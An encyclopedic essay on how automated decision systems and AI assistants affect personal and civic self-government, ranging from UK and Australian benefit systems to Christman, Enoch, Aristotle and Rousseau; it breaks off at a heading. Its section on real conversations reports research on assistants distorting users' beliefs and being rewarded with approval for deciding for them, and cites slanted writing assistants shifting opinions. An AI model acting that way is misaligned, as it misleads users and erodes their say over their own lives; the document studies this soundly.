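# Human autonomy and self-government under automated decision-making

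## Automated decisions and the meaning of self-government

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people, or that produces a score or recommendation on which the decision largely rests. Benefit agencies use such systems to check claims, banks to approve credit, employers to screen applicants and hospitals to help with diagnosis. Self-government can mean a person running their own life by their own aims, or a people sharing in making the rules they live under. Automated decisions affect self-government whenever software decides something that a person or a public might have expected to decide for themselves.

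People often don't mind having no say in an automated decision, such as how a spam filter sorts their mail. Having a say matters more when the decision is to stop a benefit or refuse an asylum claim, because the person has a great deal at stake and the state making the decision claims to act for its people.

### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest systems apply a fixed rule written by a person. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, began a large search for claimants who had moved abroad. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the procedure. The Home Office, the interior ministry, compared the list of claimants with airline passenger records and sent HMRC the names of those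 who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended the payment at once and wrote to the parent for proof of residence.

The law requires a claimant to be "ordinarily resident" in the UK, which takes judgement to establish, and the rule was a simple substitute for that test. Passenger records show only intended travel, including flights people never caught. Parents who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland by land looked as if they had never returned. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff first searched payroll records for signs of a UK job, which cleared 12% of the matches. For the rollout, HMRC moved that check to the end of the process because it judged the work too complicated for its temporary staff. It opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases proved ineligible,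 while 59% either proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check.

Other systems learn their own criteria. Developers train a model on thousands of past cases and their outcomes, and the model learns which features went with each outcome. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, offers new claimants an advance while they wait for a first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), a model uses live claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the evidence and decides. DWP does not tell the employee the score or that a model picked the case, and it mixes in requests from a control group. It also withholds the model's architecture and training data from the public.

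The Home Office uses a language model, the newest kind of automated system, to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed fifty pages, into short summaries for caseworkers. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critique by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, dates the full rollout to April 2026 and identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. That month, the minister Alex Norris told Parliament that the tool only aids caseworkers and that they cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). The Open Rights Group objects that the tool writes new text instead of retrieving passages, so it can leave out an important fact. If the caseworker never goes back to the transcript, such an omission may determine the outcome even though the tool does not make the decision.

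Governments disagree about whether tools like these make decisions. DWP says its model involves "no automated decision making", since a person always makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a much broader definition. It includes any system that contributes at any point, whether with a score, a recommendation or a summary, and excludes only software that applies clear legal criteria without judgement, such as a minimum age of 18. The broader view seems better, partly because a single case usually involves several decisions. With Universal Credit advances, the model decides whose requests an employee will examine, and the employee then decides whether to refuse them.

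### In, on and out of the loop

Apart from how their software works, automated systems differ in how much a person has to do with the result. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), on robotic weapons, distinguishes three degrees of involvement. With a human in the loop, the robot can select a target and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot acts without any human input. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper, uses the same terms for decisions outside war.

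For benefits, a human is in the loop if payments continue until an official stops them or, for an advance, if only an official can refuse it. A human is on the loop if payments stop automatically and an official can restore them. HMRC's 2025 rollout came close to this, since HMRC suspended payments as soon as it found a match and staff weighed the parent's evidence afterwards. When an official must act first, the state bears the delay rather than the family.

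Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an example of the third arrangement. It penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss required tasks, such as appointments and job searches, and the last penalty is loss of the payment. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payment, but the agencies did not update the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 964 people lost their income support before the responsible department paused these cancellations in July 2024, and another 45 lost theirs afterwards. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Australian government, found the cancellations unlawful. Staff judged whether job seekers had a reasonable excuse, but no staff member was involved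 in the cancellation step, where the new law required one.

These labels describe a system's design, and practice can differ from it. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with an operator on the loop if the supervision was very limited. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view of civilian decisions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if the official formally makes the decision. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

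### Governing oneself and governing together

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, the ability to act as one wants. Autonomy depends on whether those wants are really one's own, and theories differ on when they are. Someone whose desires were instilled by a skilled manipulator may be free to satisfy them and still not govern herself.

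A person can also lack local autonomy in one part of life while keeping global autonomy over life as a whole. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter on the ethics of algorithmic systems, gives the example of a woman who controls most of her life but whose employer ignores her requests for different projects. The chapter also distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from its exercise. A disenfranchised person in an apartheid state has the capacity, but the regime prevents them from exercising it.

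Civic autonomy is the self-government of people as citizens, who share in making the rules they live under. It requires other citizens with the same standing, and institutions through which people vote, argue, stand for office and hold officials to account.

Personal and civic autonomy can each exist without the other. Imagine a doctor who lives under a despot who takes no interest in his subjects' private lives. She chose her profession, marriage and religion after careful thought, and no one interferes. But the despot writes the laws, sets the taxes and dismisses any judge who displeases him. The doctor has a good deal of personal autonomy but no civic autonomy.

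A voter in a well-run democracy might turn out at every election, with a vote that counts for as much as anyone's, and follow every recommendation his phone gives him in the rest of his life. He takes the job it ranks first, rents the flat it suggests and dates the people it selects. He shares in governing his country but barely governs himself, because he never asks whether he wants any of them. Someone who takes advice still runs her own life if she picks the adviser for good reasons and can drop the adviser. If the man also begins to vote as the phone suggests, he keeps his civic standing but makes little use of it.

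An automated system can therefore damage one form of self-government without affecting the other. Recommendation software mainly affects how people form their own aims. A government system that enforces a rule no citizen could influence affects civic autonomy, even if everyone under it chooses jobs and friends freely. Some writers fear a general condition of "algocracy", or algorithmic rule, in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Stopping a person's benefit can affect both forms, because she loses money she needs to carry out her plans and may have had no part in making the rule.

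### Four questions about one decision

People who object to an automated decision may be asking whether it is correct, whether it is fair, who had the right to make it, or whether the people it affects can challenge it. In practice, a decision can be acceptable on one of these grounds and not on another.

DWP's advances model shows that a system can do well on correctness and worse on fairness. It was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as selecting requests at random. But DWP's own fairness assessment of July 2025 found that the model referred non-UK nationals for checking more often than UK nationals, although staff then refused the two groups at equivalent rates. For some age groups, it made more referrals and was right less often. DWP judged the concern minimal because staff review every referral and genuine claimants were typically delayed by one day, but it committed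 to retraining the model.

An American case raises a separate issue, the right to decide. In 2025 officials of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. They gave it short descriptions of the projects and, according to passages of the judgment reproduced by Techdirt (2026), asked whether each one related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government in May 2026. According to The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026), she found that the selection unconstitutionally discriminated by viewpoint and that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, which were worth more than $100 million. The finding on authority would apply even if ChatGPT had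 classified every project correctly.

In the Child Benefit affair, the main grievance was how hard it was for claimants to respond. HMRC offered reconsideration and appeal, but it stopped the money first. For travel to most European countries, the letter it sent parents was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants. Since March 2026 it has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments, which matters to eligible parents even if HMRC's matching is no better than before. DWP's record shows a narrower gap. Claimants can appeal against a refused advance in the usual way, but the record lists no separate process for challenging the model.

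Better data or a better model can make automated decisions more accurate and fairer, but greater accuracy cannot give anyone the right to decide or give the people affected a chance to challenge the decision. Self-government depends on these two conditions, which concern the relation between those who decide and those who live with the decision.

### An invented benefits office

An example with invented figures makes it easier to keep the results the same while the relation changes. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month and an automated system stops payment on 500 of them. In 400 cases the system is right, because the claimant was not entitled to payment. In the other 100 it is wrong, and people lose money they are legally owed.

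They are also favourable to the system, since four stops in five are correct, a much better record than HMRC's matching achieved in 2025. If all 9,500 claims that the office pays are sound, the system handles 99% of all claims correctly, and the office could truthfully advertise that figure. For a claimant whose payment has just stopped, it is more useful to know that the chance of a mistake is one in five.

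The office could run this same system in several ways:

- Opaque: the claimant learns that the payment has stopped and nothing about why.
- Explained: the letter gives the reason, for instance that travel records show an absence of 13 weeks.
- Reviewed by an official: a person examines each of the 500 cases before the stop takes effect and can let the payment through.
- Open to appeal: the payment stops, but the claimant can take the case to someone with the power to restore it.
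- Approved by vote: citizens or their representatives have debated the system and voted to adopt it.

The office can combine these. Review and appeal can change the results by restoring payments to some of the 100 or, if the official errs, to some of the 400. An explanation alone restores nobody's payments, though it may show a claimant what to dispute. A vote changes none of the 500 stops, so anyone who thinks it makes the system more acceptable must value something other than the results.

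## Personal autonomy and the choice to hand over a decision

None of the claimants at the invented benefits office chose the system that can stop their payments. But people do choose many other automated systems, such as software that plans their route, invests their savings or words a difficult message. Handing over a decision in this way can be an ordinary part of running one's life, like hiring an accountant, or it can be a way to stop running it. The difference depends on what personal autonomy requires, which philosophers disagree about.

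### Desires that are one's own

The most influential theories of personal autonomy start from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. On this view, a smoker acts autonomously if he is content to smoke, but not if he lights up while hating the craving. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, put more emphasis on the capacity to reflect on one's desires without being manipulated, and to either accept them or try to change them.

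On both views, someone who follows an app's recommendations governs herself if she endorses doing so. This condition may be too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an oppressor who shaped a person's desires may also have led her to endorse them, and requiring her to endorse that endorsement starts an infinite regress. Endorsement is also ambiguous. An addict meets the condition if endorsing a desire means only admitting that it is there, but if it means approving of the desire, most people fail, because they have traits that they dislike but that are still their own.

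John Christman answered by looking at how people come to have their values. On his view, as Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe it in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, autonomy requires competence and authenticity. A competent person can form intentions that carry out her values and can reflect critically on those values. Her values are authentic if she would not feel alienated from them after sustained and undistorted reflection, including on how she acquired them. Alienation here means finding that a value does not fit an acceptable story of who she is over time. She need not actually carry out this reflection. Suppose a man's taste for expensive watches comes from two years of targeted videos. The taste is authentic if he would not mind learning this, but not if he would feel that someone had planted it. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch proposes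 a different historical test, under which a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played a certain kind of role in causing it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out fairly complex plans, adequate options to choose from, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. John Danaher's *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life* (2019) builds on these conditions to assess digital assistants. A tenant who sees only the four flats that a letting app ranks highest may be happy with her choice and how she made it, but still have chosen from a narrower range than she supposes. More options do not always help, since people who face too many may be unable to decide. Danaher doubts that digital assistants do much harm to the mental abilities on Raz's list, because an assistant is useful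 only to someone who already has complicated goals.

Relational theories, such as Marina Oshana's, make autonomy depend partly on a person's standing with other people. Rubel and his co-authors give the example of Bari, who has little money, lives in an isolated community and must care for her relatives and obey her husband, though she has a good deal of latitude in how she does these things. Bari lacks autonomy over her life as a whole, even if she has come to prefer that life. Rubel and his co-authors combine Oshana's social conditions with Christman's psychological ones. However, social conditions seem to rule out some ways of life in advance. A monk who freely and rationally vows obedience to his abbot would not count as autonomous, and he might reasonably object to that judgment.

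Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, combine these strands in a single model for assessing AI. It covers a person's capacities, other people's duties to respect them, the respect she actually receives, her self-respect, her use of the capacities, and resources such as money, legal rights and information. On this model, someone who can govern herself but never does so lacks a part of autonomy, even if everyone around her respects her. They argue that software cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because it has no duties, but that it still ought to be certain ways, and its designers and users have a duty to make it so.

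### Having the say

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that the word "autonomy" covers two values, sovereignty and non-alienation. Sovereignty is having the final word, and non-alienation is living by one's deep commitments. He imagines that he has adopted a diet for the sake of his health and his family, and then gives in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forces him, but he acts against his deep commitments, so he lacks non-alienation. If his son, who knows his weakness, takes the dessert away while he protests, Enoch's life follows his commitments more closely, but he loses sovereignty.

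Full autonomy also requires a link between sovereignty and non-alienation. In another of Enoch's examples, a man who keeps kosher finds bacon tempting, and the owner of his cafeteria places it away from eye level because people tend to take what they see first. The man can still have the bacon, so he keeps his sovereignty. He also eats as his religion requires, so he is not alienated. But any proper explanation of why he left the bacon must mention the owner. Enoch compares him to a good archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke rather than through skill. A person is fully autonomous when she lives by her values as a result of having the say.

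Enoch mentions Mikhail Valdman, who argues that something very like sovereignty has no value. Whether he is right matters for delegation, because software can bring a person's life closer to their values while taking away their say over it. A savings app does this when it moves money out of reach on payday and locks it until retirement.

### When handing over is autonomous

Together, the theories support four conditions for an autonomous choice to hand over a decision. The person must understand what she is handing over, and the aims that guide the decision must remain hers. She must be able to take the decision back, which protects her sovereignty. She must also keep her ability to judge, because without it she could not tell when to take the decision back. Particular cases show how all four conditions need refining.

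A route planner poses little threat to a driver's autonomy, because she chooses the destination and can ignore the planner at any junction, even though she does not know how it computes the route. James Stacey Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises a person's autonomy, contrary to a common justification for informed consent in medicine. That seems right about the driver, whose ignorance of the software does not reduce her control over where she goes. It is less convincing if the company hides that its planner sends drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, since Enoch counts misleading people among the clearest offences against autonomy. So she needs to know which decision she is handing over and whose interests the system serves, but not how it works.

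The driver may also lose her sense of direction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of AI assistants, that such a loss need not matter, because someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars sees the world as accurately as before and can act on her values just as well. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, take a similar view of a programmer who writes worse code unaided but better code with an assistant. The driver therefore doesn't need to keep the skill itself, but she must still be able to notice when the planner serves her badly.

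Errors are much harder to notice when a system picks someone's investments. Suppose a woman of 35 enters a retirement age and a tolerance for risk, and software chooses her funds. A wrong turning becomes obvious within minutes, but a poor portfolio can look sound for decades. Buijsman and colleagues point out that damage to a shovel is visible, while most AI systems give no sign of when they are failing, so users cannot tell when to be suspicious. The software may also choose funds that don't match her aims, perhaps because the questionnaire never asked whether she minds owning tobacco shares, or because the provider earns more from some funds than from others. She can withdraw her money, minus any losses. Her delegation can still be autonomous if she knows how the provider makes its money and has someone independent check the results now and then.

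Danaher thinks that software which follows a user's stated preferences plainly supports autonomy, but that software which predicts them does so much less clearly. An assistant that votes as it predicts a voter would relies on her past, and an election campaign might have changed her mind. She can dismiss the assistant before the next election but cannot recall a ballot already cast. The greatest harm is to her judgement. John Stuart Mill thought that people keep their judgement by using it, and Immanuel Kant complained of adults who let guardians think for them. A voter who has not considered a candidate for twenty years can hardly check whether the assistant still votes as she would.

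People who give binding advance instructions deliberately give up reversibility. Danaher wrote his chapter with the help of an app that blocked his access to other apps, and he argues that such self-restraint promotes autonomy because people's own weaknesses can interfere with what they most want to do. A gambler might likewise tell his bank to refuse all payments to bookmakers for a year, with no early release. If he later tries to bet, the bank's software declines the payment. This overrides his protest, as in Enoch's example of his son and the dessert, but here the man himself gave the order. Frankfurt could say that the instruction expresses his will better than the craving does. The case is harder if he has calmly changed his mind, because the instruction then enforces an aim he no longer has. A short term and a narrow scope limit the damage, as would a person at the bank who could hear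 his reasons and lift the block.

A contract of slavery has neither limit. Suppose a woman sells herself for life, with full information and no pressure, and never regrets it. If autonomy requires only endorsement, she may be autonomous even as a slave. Relational theorists reply that nobody in her position governs her own life, however voluntarily she entered it. The two sides may be judging different things, since she can sign autonomously even if the life that follows is not autonomous. The gambler's bank can refuse one kind of payment for a year, while her owner, however kind, can command anything at any time. Philosophers use the term "domination" for subjection to such uncontrolled power. An assistant with irrevocable control over someone's money, contracts and correspondence would be more like the owner than the bank. A reversibility requirement should therefore let people bind themselves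 for a limited time and purpose, but not permanently give up the power to decide.

### An assistant that predicts every choice

Reversibility might seem unnecessary if an assistant never got anything wrong. Imagine a man who lets an assistant choose his job, his flat, his friends and his vote, and suppose that it always chooses exactly as he would have done. One could argue as follows that he has lost nothing:

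1. The assistant always makes the choice that he would have made himself.
2. If so, his life follows his own values as closely as it would have if he had done the choosing.
3. A person whose life follows his values that closely is as autonomous as he would have been if he had done the choosing.
4. Therefore, handing his choices to the assistant leaves his autonomy intact.

The first premise assumes that there is already a fact about what he would choose. There probably is one about breakfast, but people deciding whether to have a child or leave a profession often work out what they value in the course of deciding, and until then there may be nothing settled to predict. A real assistant also has an owner, and *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* points out that algorithms can represent the interests of third parties, though people often take them for impartial extensions of the self.

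Software can also make its predictions come true by changing the user. Buijsman and colleagues cite work by Kasirzadeh and Evans, who found that recommender systems readily promote polarising political content early on, which makes users more likely to accept recommendations later. A match between prediction and preference is then weak evidence that the choice reflects the user's own values. Someone who defends the argument can stipulate a perfect and disinterested assistant, which is fair in a thought experiment, but the conclusion then doesn't apply to any assistant people can buy.

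The second premise weakens over time because making choices changes people. After twenty years, "what he would have chosen" describes a hypothetical man who kept making his own choices. The actual man has not, and may want different things. If the assistant keeps following the hypothetical man's choices, it gives the actual man a life that fits someone else's values. If it follows the actual man's wishes, it follows values that its own service helped to form, and on Christman's theory those values are his only if, on reflection, he could accept how they were formed. The premise looks safest when the delegation is short or confined to a narrow matter.

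Even if the first two premises hold, the third reduces autonomy to non-alienation. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks how much it matters that someone would have consented. The usual objection is that consent is a power that has an effect only when a person uses it, so hypothetical consent counts for no more than a race someone would have won. Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent can still matter. A doctor may give blood to an unconscious patient who would have agreed to it, because the transfusion fits her deep commitments. But hypothetical consent can address only the concern about non-alienation, not the one about sovereignty. Moreover, the man with the assistant is awake, so the assistant could have asked him.

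Someone who shares Valdman's view of sovereignty will keep the third premise and accept the conclusion. A more promising defence is that the man did have the say when he appointed the assistant, as people think they do when they hire an accountant. If so, his autonomy depends on the appointment and his power to end it, not on the assistant's perfect predictions. He would keep more autonomy with a fallible assistant he could overrule than with an infallible one he could not dismiss.

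How much autonomy a person gives up by handing over a decision depends on the decision. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that having to stop at red lights hardly affects a person's autonomy, whereas a restriction on her religion affects it much more. Similarly, a person who permanently lets software choose his socks gives up very little autonomy.

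### Skill and influence

Real assistants predict imperfectly, and researchers have begun to measure how relying on them affects people. Buijsman and colleagues review this work to see how reliance affects autonomy within a particular domain, such as medicine or investing. They base their account of autonomy on Christman and the AI ethicist Carina Prunkl, and look for damage to both competence and authenticity.

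In one experiment on competence, students reviewed one another's work with the help of an AI tool and made concrete, relevant suggestions. After they lost access to the tool, their comments became shorter and more generic, and more of them needed revision. The researchers did not follow the students over the long term, so the result shows dependence on the tool rather than the loss of a skill they once had. In another study, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on decision-support systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their tasks unaided. That is closer to losing a skill, though the evidence is self-reported.

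People can keep repeating an AI system's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to classify medical images and gave some of them a biased AI system as an aid. Those with the aid made more errors, in the direction of its bias, and they still made more errors in a second round without it. People who trusted the system more also made more mistakes. The single unaided round came straight after the aided one, so it is thin evidence of a lasting change.

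Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found something similar with opinions. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that the researchers had slanted for or against it. Both their posts and the views they gave afterwards leaned toward the assistant's position. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it contradicted them. This is a difficulty for Christman's test, which depends on how a person would react to the history of her values, because she can hardly apply it to a change she never noticed.

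Buijsman and colleagues conclude that people should not have the job of correcting a machine that does the whole task, because their attention drifts and their skills fade. They prefer to give the person a complete task of her own. Two radiologists normally examine every breast scan, but Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had one radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went for further tests. The screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practising the skill. Similarly, someone who drafts her own letter before asking an AI assistant for its version still does a complete task herself.

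### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how people use an AI assistant outside experiments, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not match those values. Deferring to someone counts as disempowerment only if it has one of these effects.

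To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that the assistant would distort the user's view of reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over actions that express their values. These ratings mostly measure the potential for such outcomes, because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values or what they did next. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

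Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Risk varied by subject, and people seem to hand over decisions most often where their own values matter most. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. For software development, which made up some 40% of all use, the figure was below 1%.

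The researchers found signs of actual harm in a smaller number of conversations. Users appeared to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant wrote, then regretted it and felt that the words were not theirs. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may not tell the assistant. The researchers also rated each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user's judgement declined over months, or whether she could have stopped relying on the assistant.

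In a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, the risks became more common over time, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models came out at about that time, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide.

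Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than the average conversation. Their ratings were well below average when there were signs that they had already acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a similar problem with decisions. Someone whose judgement an assistant has gradually replaced may be satisfied, so her satisfaction is no evidence that she still decides for herself. High ratings may also reflect a considered wish to defer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. In either case, a developer who trains a model to win approval may be rewarding it for making decisions for people. Current models do little to return those decisions to users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which scores models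 against criteria drawn up with experts, they met on average 47.1% of the criteria for giving information in a way that preserves the user's autonomy.

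## Civic autonomy from Aristotle to Mill

Someone who dislikes how an AI assistant handles her decisions can stop using it, but a welfare claimant cannot opt out of the law that governs her benefit. She can govern herself in that part of her life only together with other citizens. Philosophers discussed this shared self-government long before they wrote about personal autonomy. The Greek word *autonomia*, formed from the words for "self" and "law", first described cities. In the fifth century BC, Greeks used it mostly for a city that kept its own laws when a stronger power might have imposed others. The 421 BC peace treaty between Athens and Sparta guaranteed *autonomia* to Delphi, home of the oracle.

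Autonomy in this sense meant freedom from foreign rule. It did not settle who should rule within the city, so a city could be autonomous while a few rich families decided everything.

### Taking turns, or leaving it to those who know

In *Politics*, Aristotle defines a citizen in the strict sense as someone who shares in judging cases and holding office. Living in the city is not enough, because foreigners and slaves live there too, and neither is the right to sue and be sued, which a treaty can give to foreigners. By that standard, a claimant who can appeal against a stopped payment has a valuable right, but she is a citizen only if she also has a part in governing.

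Aristotle contrasts a master's rule over slaves with the rule that free and equal people exercise over one another. A good citizen knows both how to govern and how to obey, and learns to govern by obeying, as a future general learns by serving under another general. Aristotle reports that Greek democrats treated ruling and being ruled in turn as a principle of liberty. They would have preferred not to be ruled at all, but since that was impossible, they took turns. They filled most offices by lot and for short terms. An official who will soon be a private person again has some reason to consider how his decisions look to those who must obey them, and some modern defenders of human judges make a similar argument. Aristotle excluded women and slaves from citizenship, and said that the best state would also exclude manual workers.

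Aristotle's teacher Plato thought that ruling required a kind of knowledge that few people could acquire. In the *Republic*, he compares democratic politics to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, they insist that nobody can teach it, and they think the true navigator useless.

The main speaker in Plato's *Statesman* defends rule by experts. A doctor who operates on an unwilling patient is still a doctor, he says, provided that the treatment follows medical knowledge and does the patient good. Similarly, the only real government is one whose rulers possess the science of ruling, with or without law, and whether or not their subjects are willing. He thinks law is a poor substitute for such rulers because it applies one simple rule to people whose lives differ. Lawmakers settle for general rules, as athletics trainers settle for one programme for a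 whole class, because nobody could sit beside each person all his life and tell him exactly what to do.

Software weakens that last reason, because an assistant can accompany a person all day and a benefits system can weigh hundreds of details in every claim. If general laws exist only because a ruler's time is limited, a machine with enough knowledge would leave little reason to keep them.

In Plato's *Statesman*, the Visitor considers the popular view that anyone with a better law must first persuade the city to adopt it. He replies that a patient whom a doctor has forced to get well cannot complain of unscientific treatment. The patient can still complain, however, that the doctor had no right to force him. The comparison also assumes an agreed aim. Doctor and patient both want health, whereas citizens disagree about whether a benefits office should care more about preventing fraud or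 about paying every family what it is owed. Expertise does not settle that disagreement, just as knowing how to navigate does not settle where a ship should go. Plato himself did not think obedience was the ideal for everyone. In *Republic*, he says that it is best to be governed by one's own reason, and by someone else's only if one's own is too weak.

Aristotle answers the case for rule by experts in several ways. Many ordinary people may judge better together than a few good ones, as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for, although he doubts that this holds for every crowd. Sometimes the user is also a better judge than the maker, as a guest is of a dinner or an occupant is of a house. Parents in Northern Ireland, for example, could probably have warned HMRC about the gap in its travel records. Aristotle also answers the complaint that law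 is too rigid. He describes law as reason without desire, whereas passion can distort the judgement of even the best ruler, and he observes that a patient who suspected his doctor of taking bribes from his enemies would rather be treated from a book. This argument seems to favour software, which has no passions, although the people who commission it may be swayed by theirs.

None of these replies covers a ruler who surpasses everyone else put together. Aristotle says it would be wrong to make such a person take turns being ruled, and that everyone else should obey him "not in turn, but always". His case for taking turns therefore depends on rough equality among citizens. He had in mind excellence of character as well as political skill, and a program that calculates well has at most the skill. Still, anyone who defends self-government because the people are the best available judges has to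 give up self-government if a machine judges better. The contemporary philosopher David Estlund avoids this conclusion by denying that superior knowledge gives anyone the right to rule.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), based self-government on freedom instead of good judgement. He wanted to know whether any government could be legitimate, given what people are like. His argument has several steps:

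1. People need the protection of their combined strength, but each must still obey only himself and remain as free as before. The social contract has to make this possible.
2. Each person gives all his rights to the whole community. Since everyone does so on the same terms, nobody acquires a master and nobody has a reason to make the terms harsh.
3. The community makes law by its general will, which aims at the common interest. Adding up what each person wants for himself gives only the "will of all", which may be quite different.
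4. A citizen who obeys such a law obeys a rule that he shared in making, so he remains free.

The fourth step depends on Rousseau's unusual idea of freedom. He distinguishes natural liberty, limited only by a person's own strength, from civil liberty, limited by the general will. He adds moral liberty, which makes a person master of himself. Acting on mere appetite is slavery, he writes, while "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty".

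For Rousseau, the general will must come from all the citizens and apply to all of them. The people may decide that only residents can claim a benefit, but may not pass a law to stop one named woman's payments. Applying the law to her is a job for the government, as the people's agent. The people can appoint agents to carry out laws but not to make them, because nobody can will something on another's behalf. Rousseau thought the English were wrong to call themselves free, because they were free only while electing Parliament and became slaves once the election was over.

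Rousseau's theory has trouble explaining how citizens who vote against a law are still free when they have to obey it. He answers that a vote is a way to find out the general will, so the outvoted citizens were wrong about it. Many readers find this sinister, especially beside his remark that the community may force a disobedient citizen "to be free". His answer also seems to invite rule by machine, because if citizens can be wrong about the general will, a system with good data on everyone's interests might identify it more reliably than they do.

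Rousseau's account of the lawgiver blocks that inference. He doubted that a people could draft good laws unaided, and imagined a drafter of superior intelligence who understood all human passions without feeling any of them. He noted that Greek cities had often brought in foreigners to do this work. But the lawgiver has no right to enact laws. Only the general will can bind citizens, and nobody can be sure that a proposal agrees with it until the people have voted freely. The people cannot give away their right to make laws, even if they want to. John Locke had earlier argued, similarly, that legislatures could not transfer their power to make laws. Rousseau's lawgiver must not govern either, because a person who controlled both the laws and the people would bend the laws to his own purposes. Rousseau's example was Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, who gave up the throne before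 giving the city its laws.

Some people hope AI will be something close to an intelligence that understands passions and has none. On Rousseau's view, a system could draft every rule the benefits office applies, and do it better than any committee, without making claimants less free, as long as the people then voted on the rules. The draft would have no authority until they did, however good it was.

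It is difficult for citizens to vote on rules they cannot read, and DWP keeps the design of its advances model from the public. Rousseau allows a government to carry out the law, and one could say that the model only helps to do this. That is reasonable when software picks files for checking, but less so when an official shortcut replaces the legal test, as HMRC's 12-week rule did for Child Benefit.

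Rousseau also foresaw a difficulty when whoever drafts the laws is much cleverer than the voters. People who cannot follow a lawgiver's reasons cannot be convinced by them, so past lawgivers claimed that their laws came from the gods. Citizens who approve a rule because an impressive machine wrote it are in a similar position. They have voted, but they have hardly prescribed the rule to themselves. However, most existing law also fails Rousseau's strict standard, because officials draft statutes, representatives pass them, and few voters read them. The objection therefore does not apply only to machine drafting.

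### Kant on thinking for oneself

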